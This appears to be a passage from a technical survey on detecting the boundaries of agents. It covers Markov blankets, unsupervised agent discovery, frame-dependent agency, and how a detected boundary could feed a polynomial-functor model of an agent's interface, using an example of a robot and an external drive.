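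Another test used simulated particles that gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. The algorithm found five objects, counting the simple membrane and the later, more complex one as two of them. A biologist would probably say that one membrane had changed its shape. If an agent modifies its own boundary, a method for finding boundaries could similarly report that the old agent has disappeared and a new one has replaced it.

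Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, searches for agents in unlabeled data. Since every real boundary lets some information through, he accepts a blanket if the inside and outside share no more than a small amount ε of information once the blanket is known. His program groups variables that carry information about each other and tests whether each group has such a blanket. If a test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. On simulated agents, it soon merged any that interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, even when they were far apart, as with solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Zarncke proposes to handle movement with quantities that stay the same when an agent moves. He doesn't yet have a method that works on real-world data.

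Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces a sharp boundary with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space. The number measures how strongly the point's surroundings separate inside from outside. This suits clouds or flames, but a polynomial needs definite inputs and outputs, so a modeler would have to choose a cutoff.

### The boundary as a choice

A successful algorithm may discover real boundaries or only useful ways of dividing things up. In *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) argues that blankets can be actual boundaries of systems, not just tools. He is replying to Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, who warn against mistaking a modeling device for a border in the world. The warning is reasonable because blankets depend on which variables the model contains. If a model describes the robot's controller and drive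 with a single variable, no blanket can separate them. Beck and Ramstead largely side with Bruineberg, since they value labels for prediction and data compression and claim no metaphysical significance for them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behavior to them. They argue that we can judge each of these properties only relative to a choice that the system doesn't settle. For the boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. The choice of boundary can also affect measurable quantities. For example, the best policy for a learning program can depend on whether its boundary includes all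 the layers of its neural network or only the last few.

Even if a boundary is only a modeler's choice, an agent can still modify its own boundary. Speed also depends on a chosen reference frame, yet a car can accelerate relative to the road. Similarly, a modeler can choose one criterion for boundaries and apply it throughout. If that criterion puts the drive outside the robot at noon and inside it an hour later, something in the world has changed while the modeler's criterion has stayed the same. But researchers don't agree on a criterion. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that the choice might depend on predictive or explanatory power.

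In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer's choices can have consequences the observer doesn't choose. They first fix the agent's possible actions and sensor values, which they call the interface. The observer then picks a "good set" of states in which the agent should stay, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C for a thermostat. They prove that if the agent can keep the system in the good set, the observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although these beliefs may be trivial. Another observer might attribute other goals and beliefs to the same machine, but whether an interpretation fits depends on how the machine behaves.

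### From a detected boundary to a polynomial

Each of these approaches could supply part of what a polynomial model needs. Beck and Ramstead's method comes closest to supplying a changing interface. If it finds a boundary with j two-valued outputs and k two-valued inputs, the interface at that moment is 2^j · y^(2^k). When the labels change, j and k can change too.

In the general form of Beck and Ramstead's model, the probability that an element's label changes depends only on the state of the boundary, much as the next interface in a polynomial tree depends only on what crosses the boundary. Three obstacles remain to building such a tree from their model. The version that Beck and Ramstead tested drops this dependence to make the calculations manageable. Their label changes are also random, whereas a tree needs a definite next interface, so a modeler would have to add the result of each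 random change to the inputs. Finally, data from one run cover only one path through the tree, but the tree needs an interface for every path the run could have taken.

No published work seems to use a detected boundary in a polynomial model. Work on polynomials still starts with the interface. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomials to compare gene networks with software agents and defines a capability by an interface that the modeler writes down. Smithe regards polynomial interfaces as generalized Markov blankets, but he too assumes them from the start. Some work on survival also assumes the boundary, though it doesn't use polynomials. For example, *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) notes that any partition is possible in principle, then divides its models into agents and a shared environment.

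Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* suggests why the two kinds of work are hard to combine. Participants at a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries went through the terms in a talk by Virgo and found that they each understood even basic words such as "system" differently. The post proposes that a theory should first specify what an interface is, then define a system as something that has an interface, and then define how systems interact. It mentions polynomial functors as another possible starting point. It lists "part of the system" among the ideas that still need a definition, and that definition is needed to say whether the drive is part of the robot.

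### The external drive again

The Markov blanket criterion can at least make the question about the drive more definite. Suppose that only the robot can read the drive or write to it. Then the images, reports and ticks the robot receives, together with its visible positions, form a blanket around the controller and the drive. Adding the bits that pass between the controller and the drive gives a second blanket, around the controller alone. Both boundaries meet the criterion, but Beck and Ramstead's preference for simple descriptions probably favors the first, because its interface, y^4 + y^2 + y, allows 7 combinations of output and input per round, while the second's, 2y^8 + 2y^4 + 2y^2, allows 28.

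If another machine can also use the drive, its bits reach the drive without passing through the robot's camera, arm or clock. The first blanket then fails, and only the boundary around the controller remains. Where the boundary lies therefore depends on what has access to the drive, which an engineer can check.

It also means the robot could move its own boundary. If it locked the drive so the other machine could no longer read from or write to it, the boundary around both controller and drive would pass the blanket test again. A wiring with memory can represent the lock, but the modeler has to apply the test from outside the polynomial model to find out that the robot now includes the drive.
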